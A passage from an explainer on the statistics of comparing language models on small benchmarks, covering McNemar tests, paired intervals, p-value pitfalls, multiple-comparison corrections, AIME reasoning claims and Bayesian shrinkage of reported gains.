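| 3 points | 7% | 2,080 |
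| 5 points | 11% | 745 |
| 10 points | 31% | 180 |
| 12 points | 43% | 123 |

These figures rely on the normal approximation and depend on the rate of discordant questions. When the gain is small, the minimum detectable effect is roughly proportional to the square root of that rate. A comparison can therefore detect a smaller gap between two versions of one model that rarely disagree than between two unrelated models. In the long-video audit, adding evidence to the model's input changed few answers, with 2.5% to 7.5% of questions discordant. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from that method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing video frames differently.

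Some benchmark papers now report the smallest gap they can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items in twelve languages, uses a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Any two of its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.42 × √(0.036/322), or 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. A single language has about 26 items, so if two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, the smallest detectable gap would be 34 points. The benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

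Reruns also lower the minimum detectable effect, because they average out run noise. With R runs per question, Miller replaces the variance of the marks with

D + (W_new + W_old)/R

where D is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. In an invented case with 198 questions, Miller finds that going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation takes D to be 1/9, but the stated assumptions (chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12. With that value the drop is from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The same slip affects Miller's estimate that a test without run noise needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain, which should be about 730. Miller's advice that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions rests on the higher figure, but it remains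 sensible, since most tests do have run noise.

### Too few questions that can change

On small test sets, testers often use an exact test instead of the normal approximation. The exact test uses only the discordant questions. If the models did not truly differ, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

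If two models have five discordant questions, all five would favor the same model by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six discordant questions, all six would favor the same model 3.1% of the time. A significant result therefore requires at least six discordant questions, and more than six if any of them favor the other model.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) applies this to a test with 60 tasks, where six tasks are 10 percentage points, so no observed gain below 10 points can be significant. A smaller true gain can produce a significant result only when chance raises the observed gain to 10 points or more. If a change truly improves 5% of tasks and harms none, the result will be significant 7.9% of the time, and the reported gain will then be at least twice the true one. Detecting such a change with 80% power would take 157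 tasks.

With 50 questions, six are worth 12 points, so the gain in the running example is the smallest that could pass the exact test. It would pass only if the new model had answered all the discordant questions correctly. The new model answered nine of them correctly and the other model answered three, so the gain does not pass (p = 0.15).

High scores make the problem worse. Sethi compared ways to improve a language model's answers by resampling or replacing the doubtful ones. The basic model made only four mistakes on 60 school mathematics problems, so even a method that corrected all four and introduced no new ones would have produced only four discordant problems. Significance required six, so the experiment could not have given a positive result. The same limit applies to any comparison with a strong older model. If the older model scores above 88% on 50 questions, it has missed fewer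 than six, and even a perfect score from the newer model would not be a significant improvement.

Sethi recommends counting the errors before spending money on the experiment, and admits not doing so. The check costs nothing if the older model's results already exist. It can rule out a test that has no chance of success, but a test that passes may still have too little power.

### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

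These limits are not confined to tests with 50 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined two public leaderboards by means of a resolution ratio:

resolution ratio = number of questions in the test / number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the ratio is below 1. The 12-point gain in the running example would need 123 questions, so its ratio is 50/123 = 0.41.

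Kotawala compared five models in pairs on each of four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 40 displayed rankings, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of 2 points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. These were paired comparisons, and unpaired ones would typically have needed about twice as many questions to match them.

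The other leaderboard ranks models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours among its ten best models were unresolved. The number of questions needed to separate two models depended heavily on how often they agreed. The models in second and third place were 1.73 points apart with a correlation of 0.93, and 778 questions would have been enough. The models in fifth and sixth place were 1.88 points apart, but their correlation was only 0.45, and they would have needed 5,786 questions.

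These counts treat the questions as independent. When Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject, six of the nine pairs were unresolved. The largest change was for the models in fourth and fifth place, which were 6.6 points apart. Resolving that gap had seemed to require only 432 questions, but the gap came mainly from particular subjects, and accounting for clustering raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the test contains. The estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects. Under other meaningful groupings of the questions, between five and nine pairs were unresolved.

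For a single pair of models, the ratio is only another way to express the observed gap divided by its standard error. It reaches 1 when the gap is 2.8 standard errors, while statistical significance requires 1.96, so a gap can be significant and still unresolved. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart. This gap was just significant under one standard test and just short of significance under another, and the ratio was about one half. Kotawala stresses that a ratio below 1 neither shows that two models are equal nor overturns a significant result.

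Noise in the observed gap also affects the ratio, because the ratio depends on how many questions a test would need to detect a gap of that size. If luck has enlarged the gap, the ratio is too favourable. For three of the seven closest pairs on the first leaderboard, the estimated number of questions needed was so uncertain that its range included the actual size of the test. The ratio is a useful warning for people who read or design leaderboards, but a developer planning a test should use the smallest gain worth detecting, chosen in advance, rather than an observed gap.

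Such planning also needs the right formula. Testers who have only a sample-size calculator for unpaired comparisons may multiply its answer by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala tried, this gives about half the correct number of questions. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

### Intervals for small paired samples

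The normal interval for a paired difference has the same weaknesses as the one for a single score. If two models agree on every question, the variance of the marks is zero and so is the width of the interval. The Bonett-Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary discordant question in favour of each model before applying the normal formula:

b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

Bonett-Price interval = b′ − c′ ± 1.96 × √( (b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²) / (n + 2) )

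In the running example, b′ is 10/52 and c′ is 4/52. The centre of the interval shrinks slightly toward zero, from 12 to 11.5 points, and the interval runs from −2.2 to 25.3 points. If the models had agreed on all 50 questions, the interval would run from −5.3 to 5.3 points.

Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method instead. It gives each model's accuracy a uniform prior and adds a third parameter for how strongly the two models' results are related, with a prior that favours a positive relation and has a mean of one third. The method draws 10,000 combinations of the three parameters from their priors and weights each by the probability that it would produce the four observed counts (both models right, only the first, only the second, neither). It then resamples these combinations in proportion to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences in accuracy as the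 credible interval.

Arawjo tested both methods, along with the bootstrap and several others, in the same two settings as the intervals for single scores. Many of the synthetic cases were deliberately extreme, with nearly all discordant questions favouring one model.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Synthetic, 15 questions | Synthetic, 100 questions | Real results, 15 questions | Real results, 100 questions | Worst synthetic case |
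|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% | 1.0% |
| Bayesian, paired | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 91.7% |

The bootstrap is clearly unsuitable for very small paired samples, although on the real results it matched the other methods by 100 questions. Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to the Bayesian method because its worst case is better, it gives fewer false positives and it runs much faster. A modified version of an older interval, by May and Johnson, was narrower than either, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

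Bonett-Price's advantage over the Bayesian method is small. Each case had only 300 simulated datasets, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the gap between the two worst cases could be largely chance. Both methods had false-positive rates well below the permitted 5% (1.2% for Bonett-Price and 2.3% for the Bayesian method), and the Bayesian method detected slightly more true differences, 24% against 20%. Bonett-Price takes a fraction of a millisecond and the Bayesian method about five milliseconds, a difference that hardly matters for a single comparison.

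A stronger reason to prefer Bonett-Price is that the Bayesian method deteriorates above about 125 questions, according to Arawjo. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 sampled combinations fit the data as the data become more informative, so the ends of the interval depend on a handful of draws. More draws or a better sampling method should help. For a routine comparison on 15 to 100 questions, Bonett-Price is the simpler choice, and a tester can calculate it by hand from b, c and n. The Bayesian method is worth the extra work when the tester wants to state the probability that the new model is better, or has a defensible prior to replace the uniform ones.

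## What a p-value says about a reported gain

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In the running example, the new model won nine of the 12 discordant questions and lost three, for a gain of 12 points. McNemar's test is the standard way to get a p-value from such counts, and its exact version is the coin-toss calculation from the previous section.

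Twelve coin tosses can fall in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways. In 299 of them (220 + 66 + 12 + 1), at least nine tosses favour the new model. In another 299, at least nine favour the old one. These count too, because a lead that large for the old model would have been equally extreme:

exact p-value = 2 × 299/4,096 = 0.146

Two equally good models with 12 discordant questions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about once in seven comparisons.

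Even a tiny test can give a significant result if the gain is large enough. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 tasks, where a new method corrects eight wrong answers and gets one wrong that was previously right. The gain is 35 percentage points, and the p-value is 2 × 10/512 = 0.039.

### The exact test and the mid-p test

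The exact p-value can take only a few values. With 12 discordant questions, it is 0.146 for a split of nine to three and 0.039 for ten to two, with nothing in between. A test at the 5% level therefore gives false positives only 3.9% of the time, and with five or fewer discordant questions it gives none. The lower false positive rate also means that the test misses more true differences.

The mid-p version reduces the problem by subtracting the probability of the observed split:

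mid-p = 0.146 − 220/4,096 = 0.092

A third version, the asymptotic test, uses a normal approximation. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which here gives 6/√12 = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.083. Some testers first subtract one from the difference, which is called a continuity correction.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the McNemar test gives a false positive at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. In a model comparison, a pair is one question put to both models.

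| Version of the test | p-value for nine to three | Average false-positive rate, 35 to 60 pairs | Highest rate in any scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.146 | 2.10% | 3.67% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.149 | 1.96% | 3.57% |
| Mid-p | 0.092 | 3.74% | 4.95% |
| Asymptotic | 0.083 | 4.35% | 5.37% |

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected test. Arawjo also chose mid-p for small AI evaluations. The continuity-corrected test is still used, for example in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, and in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias when language models grade answers.

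The gain in the running example is not significant under any of the four versions, but the choice of version can matter when there are very few discordant questions. The mid-p version needs at least five discordant questions to give a significant result (p = 0.031 if all five favour the same model), while the exact test needs at least six. A developer should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

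### Why it is not the probability of luck

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models do not differ, so it can't give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.146 therefore does not mean that there is a 14.6% chance that the gain is luck. If the "new" model were just the old one run a second time, any gain would certainly be luck, but a split of nine to three would still give a p-value of 0.146.

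The mistake is common among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods. Misreadings were widespread in every group. Giving people an estimate with a confidence interval instead of a p-value reduced some errors, but many remained.

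A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two models are equal either. In the running example, the interval runs from −1 to 25 points, so the true gain could be very large.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) shows how little one can learn from a large p-value. It compares two older machine-learning methods on 54 datasets. For two of the datasets, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.60, but the uncertainty about the difference was clearly greater for the second. The evidence that the methods performed about equally was therefore stronger for the first dataset, although the p-values were nearly the same.

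### How many significant gains are false

The probability that a significant gain is real depends on how often such changes help. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to a model, of which 20 help and 80 do nothing. Its tests have 30% power, about what 50 questions provide for a true gain of 10 points. The tests give a significant result for 6 of the 20 helpful changes and 4 (5%) of the 80 useless ones, so 4 of the 10 gains the laboratory announces are false.

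In general, if a share h of the changes helps,

false share = 0.05 × (1 − h) / ( 0.05 × (1 − h) + power × h )

With 80% power, 16 true gains and the same 4 false ones would pass, and the false share would fall from 40% to 20%. The false share depends even more on how likely the changes were to help in the first place. At 30% power, it is 14% if half of the changes help and 76% if only one in 20 does.

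These shares are averages over all results below 0.05, and results just below 0.05 are false more often. In the laboratory with 20 helpful changes, a helpful change is about three times as likely as a useless one to produce a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. There are four times as many useless changes, so about 57% of such results are false.

The tests also miss 14 of the 20 helpful changes, which are among the 90 non-significant results. A laboratory that discarded every change without a significant result would lose most of its real improvements.

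### Exaggerated gains and gains with the wrong sign

Even when a significant gain is real, its reported size is usually too large. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two errors that a significant result can contain. In a sign error (Type S), the estimate points in the wrong direction. In a magnitude error (Type M), the estimate overstates the size of the effect. The exaggeration ratio measures this overstatement as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

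Suppose the new model is truly 3 points better and the standard error is 6.7 points, as in the running example. The observed difference must be at least 13 points in either direction to be significant. Because the true gain is far smaller, only an unusually lucky or unlucky sample reaches that threshold, which happens about 7% of the time. These significant differences average 16 points in size, more than five times the true gain. In about one in nine of them, the old model appears to be significantly better.

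| True gain | Average size of a significant difference | Exaggeration ratio | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 16 points | 5.3 | 11% |
| 5 points | 16 points | 3.3 | 3% |
| 10 points | 17 points | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 19 points | 21 points | 1.1 | almost none |

On a test this small, true gains of 3 points and 10 points produce significant results of nearly the same size, so the size of a significant result mostly reflects the significance threshold. The exaggeration becomes minor only when the true gain reaches about 19 points, which the test has 80% power to detect.

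The calculation needs a plausible true gain, which Gelman and Carlin take from knowledge outside the study. A developer could use the gains that similar changes produced on larger tests. The observed gain would be a poor choice because it may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin recommend doing the calculation after a study as well as before it.

A measured gain can have the wrong sign even if it wasn't selected for significance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated a training method for computer-using agents with five random seeds. The trained agent's rate of making a particular click ranged from 0% to 86%. An earlier draft had based its main claim on a single run with no such clicks in 14 attempts. With that much variation between runs, a single measurement of a typical published improvement would be "close to a coin flip on its sign".

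### Testing many differences at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and none has a true difference, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The number of tests grows quickly when a developer compares every option with every other. Arawjo describes a developer who tries eight models with five prompts each on 30 questions. This makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs, so about 39 pairs could be significant at the 5% level by chance.

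The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 780 tests, the threshold becomes 0.000064. To meet it under the exact test, one combination would have to beat another on at least 15 of the 30 questions without losing any.

Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The tester sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose five tests give these p-values:

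| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | no |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | no |

Without a correction, four of the differences would be significant. Holm's method keeps three and Bonferroni keeps one.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods allow for the worst possible relation between the tests. Comparisons on a benchmark are often strongly related because all the models answer the same questions. If two prompts led to identical answers, both methods would still count them as two separate chances of a false positive.

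The Romano-Wolf method takes this overlap into account. It resamples whole questions, keeping all models' answers to a question together, and shifts the results so that no model is truly better. In each resample it records the largest difference, measured in standard errors, among all the comparisons. An observed difference is significant if it is larger than this maximum in 95% of the resamples. The method then removes the significant comparisons, recalculates the maximum for the rest, and repeats until it finds no more significant differences. Arawjo recommends it for sets of related comparisons, but only with at least 30 questions, because it is unstable on smaller samples.

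Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect, and many papers don't do it. *Judging the Judges* openly reports seven McNemar tests without a correction. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 30%. Partial pooling is an alternative that estimates the related scores together and shrinks the differences between them.

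### Optional stopping and selective reporting

Repeated testing of the same comparison has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests two equally good models on 50 questions and adds another 50 whenever the result is not significant. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. If the developer keeps adding questions indefinitely, a significant result is certain eventually, even though the models are equally good. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses this practice, called optional stopping, in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025).

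A developer who wants to check results as they come in can use a sequential test, whose stricter threshold remains valid however often they check. When Kotawala applied one to the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the threshold roughly doubled and one more pair of neighbouring models became unresolved.

Selective reporting is harder to correct. If a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the one with a p-value of 0.03, readers can't know that the Bonferroni threshold should have been 0.0025. Mayo points out that reporting only the cases where method A beats method B makes a small p-value misleading. She recommends choosing the comparisons in advance and adjusting the error rates for any selection.

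Public leaderboards may create the same problem, because developers can submit many versions and keep the best. After Mayo's talk on the subject, the philosopher Ben Jantzen compared this practice to hunting for small p-values. The computer scientist Ben Recht replied that his own formal analysis predicts failures on new data, but he doesn't see them in practice. Mayo was not yet convinced that the comparison holds.

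### Claimed reasoning gains on AIME

Many claims about better mathematical reasoning rely on AIME exam sets of 30 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published models with the same software and hardware, running each model ten times on the 2024 and 2025 sets. Developers had built nine of these models from one small starting model by training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows the starting model and four of the nine, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

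| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ±4.8 | 22.3% ±5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ±6.0 | 21.3% ±4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ±5.5 | 24.0% ±6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ±4.3 | 27.0% ±3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ±6.6 | 30.3% ±4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for those models or for STILL-3. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 exam, but they judged that the gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 exam. Only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across benchmarks.

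One of their arguments is too strict. They conclude that the new models don't significantly outperform the starting model because the new models' scores fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. For STILL-3 on the 2024 paper, the standard error of the difference is √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10) = 2.3 points, so its gain of 6.0 points is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Taken alone, this gain is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

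Their conclusions still hold after Holm's correction for testing nine models. On the 2024 paper, FastCuRL (p = 0.0015) and DeepScaleR (p = 0.005) remain significant, but STILL-3's p-value is above its threshold of 0.007. On the 2025 paper, only DeepScaleR remains significant. These p-values are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and they account only for noise between runs. They apply to the 30 problems in each paper, not to new problems of the same kind.

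Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the weaker 2025 results as overfitting, meaning that training improved performance on familiar problems more than on new ones. The evidence for this is weak for FastCuRL, whose gain fell from 7.6 to 4.7 points, a drop of about one standard error. Two gains are not significantly different just because one is significant and the other is not. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, a model from another family, which gained 10.0 points on the 2024 problems and lost 0.9 on the 2025 ones. The difference between those results is nearly five standard errors, too large to be noise between runs, although two sets of 30 problems can also differ by chance in how well they suit a model.

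Later work confirms how much AIME scores vary. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) repeated one evaluation many times and got scores from 56.7% to 80.0% on the 2024 exam. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that this randomness makes accuracy comparisons on 30 problems "questionable".

*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested whether training lets a model solve AIME problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. To measure false gains, it also re-evaluated an untrained copy of the model, which "newly solved" seven problems, each in exactly one of 128 attempts. After training on another model's answers, the model newly solved 11 problems at least twice, one of them 49 times. A single success is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, but dozens of successes are hard to attribute to luck.

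A modest gain on AIME can still be convincing if the comparison uses more problems, repeated runs and a paired analysis. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 120 problems from four years to test a method that recovers about 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The method beat a modified version of the starting model by 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6.

### Whether to keep the threshold

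The usual practice combines two older ideas, as Lytsy and colleagues explain. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in a particular experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead set a threshold in advance, so that a decision rule would rarely give false positives over many experiments. Critics disagree about which part to change.

Mayo wants statisticians to keep controlling error rates. In her view, a claim has little support unless someone has seriously tried to find its flaws, and a tester who reports only the best of many comparisons has not done that. She blames selective reporting and optional stopping, rather than significance tests, for results that fail to replicate. She also warns that many Bayesian methods leave the stopping rule out of the calculation, so their users have no direct grounds for objecting to a developer who tested until the result looked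 good.

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) propose lowering the p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and treating results between the two as suggestive. Their main argument is that too many findings at the 0.05 level are false, even without selective reporting. Many of them would prefer Bayesian summaries to p-values, but they think a new threshold is simple enough to gain acceptance quickly.

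In the laboratory with 100 changes, the stricter threshold would reduce the false gains from 4 to 0.4. With the same number of questions, however, power would fall from 30% to about 9%, so fewer than two true gains would pass instead of six. The false share would drop from 40% to 19%, but the remaining gains would be more exaggerated, because with a standard error of 6.7 points, a difference would have to be at least 19 points to be significant. The proposal therefore works well only if developers also enlarge their tests, and keeping 80% power takes about 70% more questions.

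*Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2019) proposes dropping significance thresholds and treating the p-value as a continuous measure, to be weighed together with prior evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman also criticizes significance as a summary of data, and says he would not normally use his own sign and magnitude calculations because they depend on significance.

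The HellaSwag gap in Kotawala's leaderboard study supports this view. Its p-value was 0.049 under the asymptotic test and 0.054 under the exact one. The evidence is practically the same, but only the first result counts as significant at the 0.05 level. But a developer with a product to announce has an interest in weighing the evidence generously, and a rule fixed in advance limits that freedom, even if its threshold is arbitrary.

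Benavoli and colleagues would replace significance tests with posterior probabilities, such as the probability that one model is better than another by more than one point. They argue that no two models are exactly equal, so a large enough test will always show a significant difference, however trivial. In one of their comparisons, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 results instead of 15, although the difference was clearly smaller than one point. This objection matters less with 50 questions, where even large gains often fail to reach significance. They also argue that developers want to know how probable it is that the new model is better, which a p-value doesn't measure at any test size.

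A posterior can give the probability that a gain is real, but calculating it requires a prior. In the running example, θ is the new model's chance of winning a discordant question. If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the nine-to-three split makes it 95% probable that the new model is better. If instead four out of five changes do nothing, as in the laboratory, and the uniform prior applies only to the remaining fifth, the same split leaves a 74% probability that the two models are equally good.

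## Adjusting a gain toward prior expectations

A prior can also correct the size of a reported gain. In the running example, the new model scored 12 points higher than the old one, with a standard error of 6.7 points. If the developer's earlier updates typically raised scores by about 2 points, a true gain of 12 would be surprising, and luck probably explains much of the observed gain. Shrinkage estimates how much of that gain is real.

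### The precision-weighted average

Suppose the developer's prior for the true gain δ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The observed gain d varies normally around δ with standard error s. According to Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of observing d if the true gain were δ:

posterior ∝ exp( −(δ − μ)²/(2τ²) ) × exp( −(d − δ)²/(2s²) )

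Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is quadratic in δ, so the posterior is again a normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(δ − μ)/τ² = (d − δ)/s²

Solving for δ gives

posterior mean = ( μ/τ² + d/s² ) / ( 1/τ² + 1/s² )

Statisticians call one divided by the variance the precision. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the observed gain, weighted by their precisions. The two precisions add up to the precision of the posterior:

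posterior standard deviation = 1 / √( 1/τ² + 1/s² )

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* that a standard way to combine several medical trials is to apply these formulas to one trial after another. A prior therefore affects the estimate in the same way as the result of an earlier study.

In the running example, let the prior have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. Its precision (1/3²) is five times that of the test result (1/6.7²), so the result gets one sixth of the weight:

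posterior mean = 2 × 5/6 + 12 × 1/6 = 3.7 points

The posterior standard deviation is 2.7 points, and the 95% credible interval runs from −1.7 to 9.0. Zero lies 1.34 standard deviations below the mean, so the true gain has a 91% chance of being positive. Under the prior alone, that chance was 75%.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, count a posterior probability above 95% as strong support for one method over another, so the 91% in this example falls short. They consider separately whether a new experiment would show the same ranking. In this example, a second test on 50 new questions would put the new model ahead only about 69% of the time, because that test would have its own noise.

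One can also express the strength of a prior as a number of questions. The marks in the running example have a variance of 0.2256, so about 250 questions would give a standard error of 3 points. The narrow prior therefore counts as much as 250 questions, and the 50 real ones make up a sixth of the total. With 500 real questions and the same success rates, they would make up two thirds of the total, and the estimate would be 8.7 points.

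A prior with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 points carries only as much information as about 23 questions. It shrinks the original 12-point gain to 8.9 points. That estimate is close to the one from 500 questions with the narrow prior, but much less certain, with a posterior standard deviation of 5.6 points instead of 1.7.

### Why an unbiased gain needs shrinking

The raw gain of 12 points is an unbiased estimate. If the developer repeated the test many times on fresh questions, the raw gains would average out to the true gain. The shrunken estimates would be off on average, and this bias is a possible objection to using them in place of the raw gain.

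van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, answer this with two calculations for a prior centred on zero. The first holds the true effect fixed and averages over possible results. The raw estimate is then right on average, and the shrunken one is too small by a fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of the true effect. The second holds the result fixed and averages over the true effects that could have produced it. Now the shrunken estimate is right on average, and the raw one is too large by the same fraction of the observed effect.

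A developer who has finished a test knows the result but not the true gain. If the narrow prior correctly describes the developer's updates, the true gains average 3.7 points among all updates that show a 12-point gain on such a test. Raw gains are unbiased over repeated tests of one update, but they overstate the true gains of this group by 8.3 points on average.

Selection strengthens the case for shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage reduces bias when people look only at interesting results, although textbooks usually present it as adding bias to reduce variance. As the threshold for attention rises, raw estimates become more exaggerated, but van Zwet and Cator prove that the average error in the size of the shrunken estimates approaches zero.

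They also prove that when a test has less than 50% power, the usual 95% intervals around its significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For example, if the true gain is 3 points and the standard error is 6.7, only about 55% of these intervals would contain the true gain.

All this assumes the prior is right, as van Zwet and Cator acknowledge. If an update truly improves a model by 12 points, estimates from 50-question tests will average only 3.7 points under the narrow prior. The benefit of shrinkage therefore depends on where the prior comes from.

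### Where a prior can come from

The most natural source for a prior is the record of comparable changes. Suppose a developer measured many earlier updates on 50 questions each, and the observed gains averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 7.3. Each gain had a standard error of about 6.7, so most of that spread is noise. The true gains had a standard deviation of about √(7.3² − 6.7²) = 2.9 points, which could be the basis for a prior like the narrow one. Using the raw spread of 7.3 as the prior standard deviation would leave too much noise in the new estimate.

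Internet companies have plenty of data for this purpose because they run thousands of A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use the whole collection of tests to improve the estimate for each one. The method treats all the effects as draws from one distribution. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns that this assumption often fails in practice because the experiments are too different from one another. AI developers have the same difficulty, since the gains from minor updates are a poor guide to the gain from a new generation of models, and there may have been only a few new generations.

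Published gains are a biased record. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers and found strikingly few close to zero, which they attribute to selective reporting. If developers announce mainly their successes, a prior built from announcements will be too optimistic. A developer's internal records are a better basis for the prior if they include the updates that didn't work.

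The prior can also come from a very broad record of past results. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main results of 23,747 randomized medical trials. They estimated how the signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) varies across trials, and used that distribution as the prior for a new trial. The distribution is a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.64 to 5.56.

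In the running example, this prior would shrink the gain from 12 to about 7.4 points, which is twice the estimate from the narrow prior. Nobody has shown that model updates resemble medical treatments, so the figure only illustrates how much the choice of comparison group matters. Centring the prior on zero also suits medical trials better than model updates, because the direction of a trial's result depends on which treatment comes first in the comparison, whereas a developer who releases an update usually has some reason to expect an improvement.

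Without a suitable record, a tester can start from a sceptical prior, centred on no gain and narrow enough to make large gains unlikely. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar described such priors for clinical trials in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (1994). For instance, a sceptic might allow a 5% chance that the true gain exceeds 5 points, which implies a standard deviation of 5/1.645, or about 3 points. The 12-point gain then shrinks to 2.0 points, with a 77% chance that the true gain is positive.

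Earlier models' answers to the same questions also provide information. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions to learn how often each model solves each question. They then calculated a new model's probable rank among the six from the particular questions it answered correctly. With 20 questions, the most likely rank had a probability of at least 65% for every model they tested. With ten or fewer, that probability fell below 50% for DeepSeek-R1, the model they examined most closely.

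This method uses prior knowledge about the questions and puts a uniform prior on the new model's ability. It gets more information from each answer, but it doesn't pull a surprising score toward what people expected. It also assumes that questions that were hard for earlier models will be hard for the new one, which is doubtful if the new model comes from another developer or was trained differently.

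### A forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro

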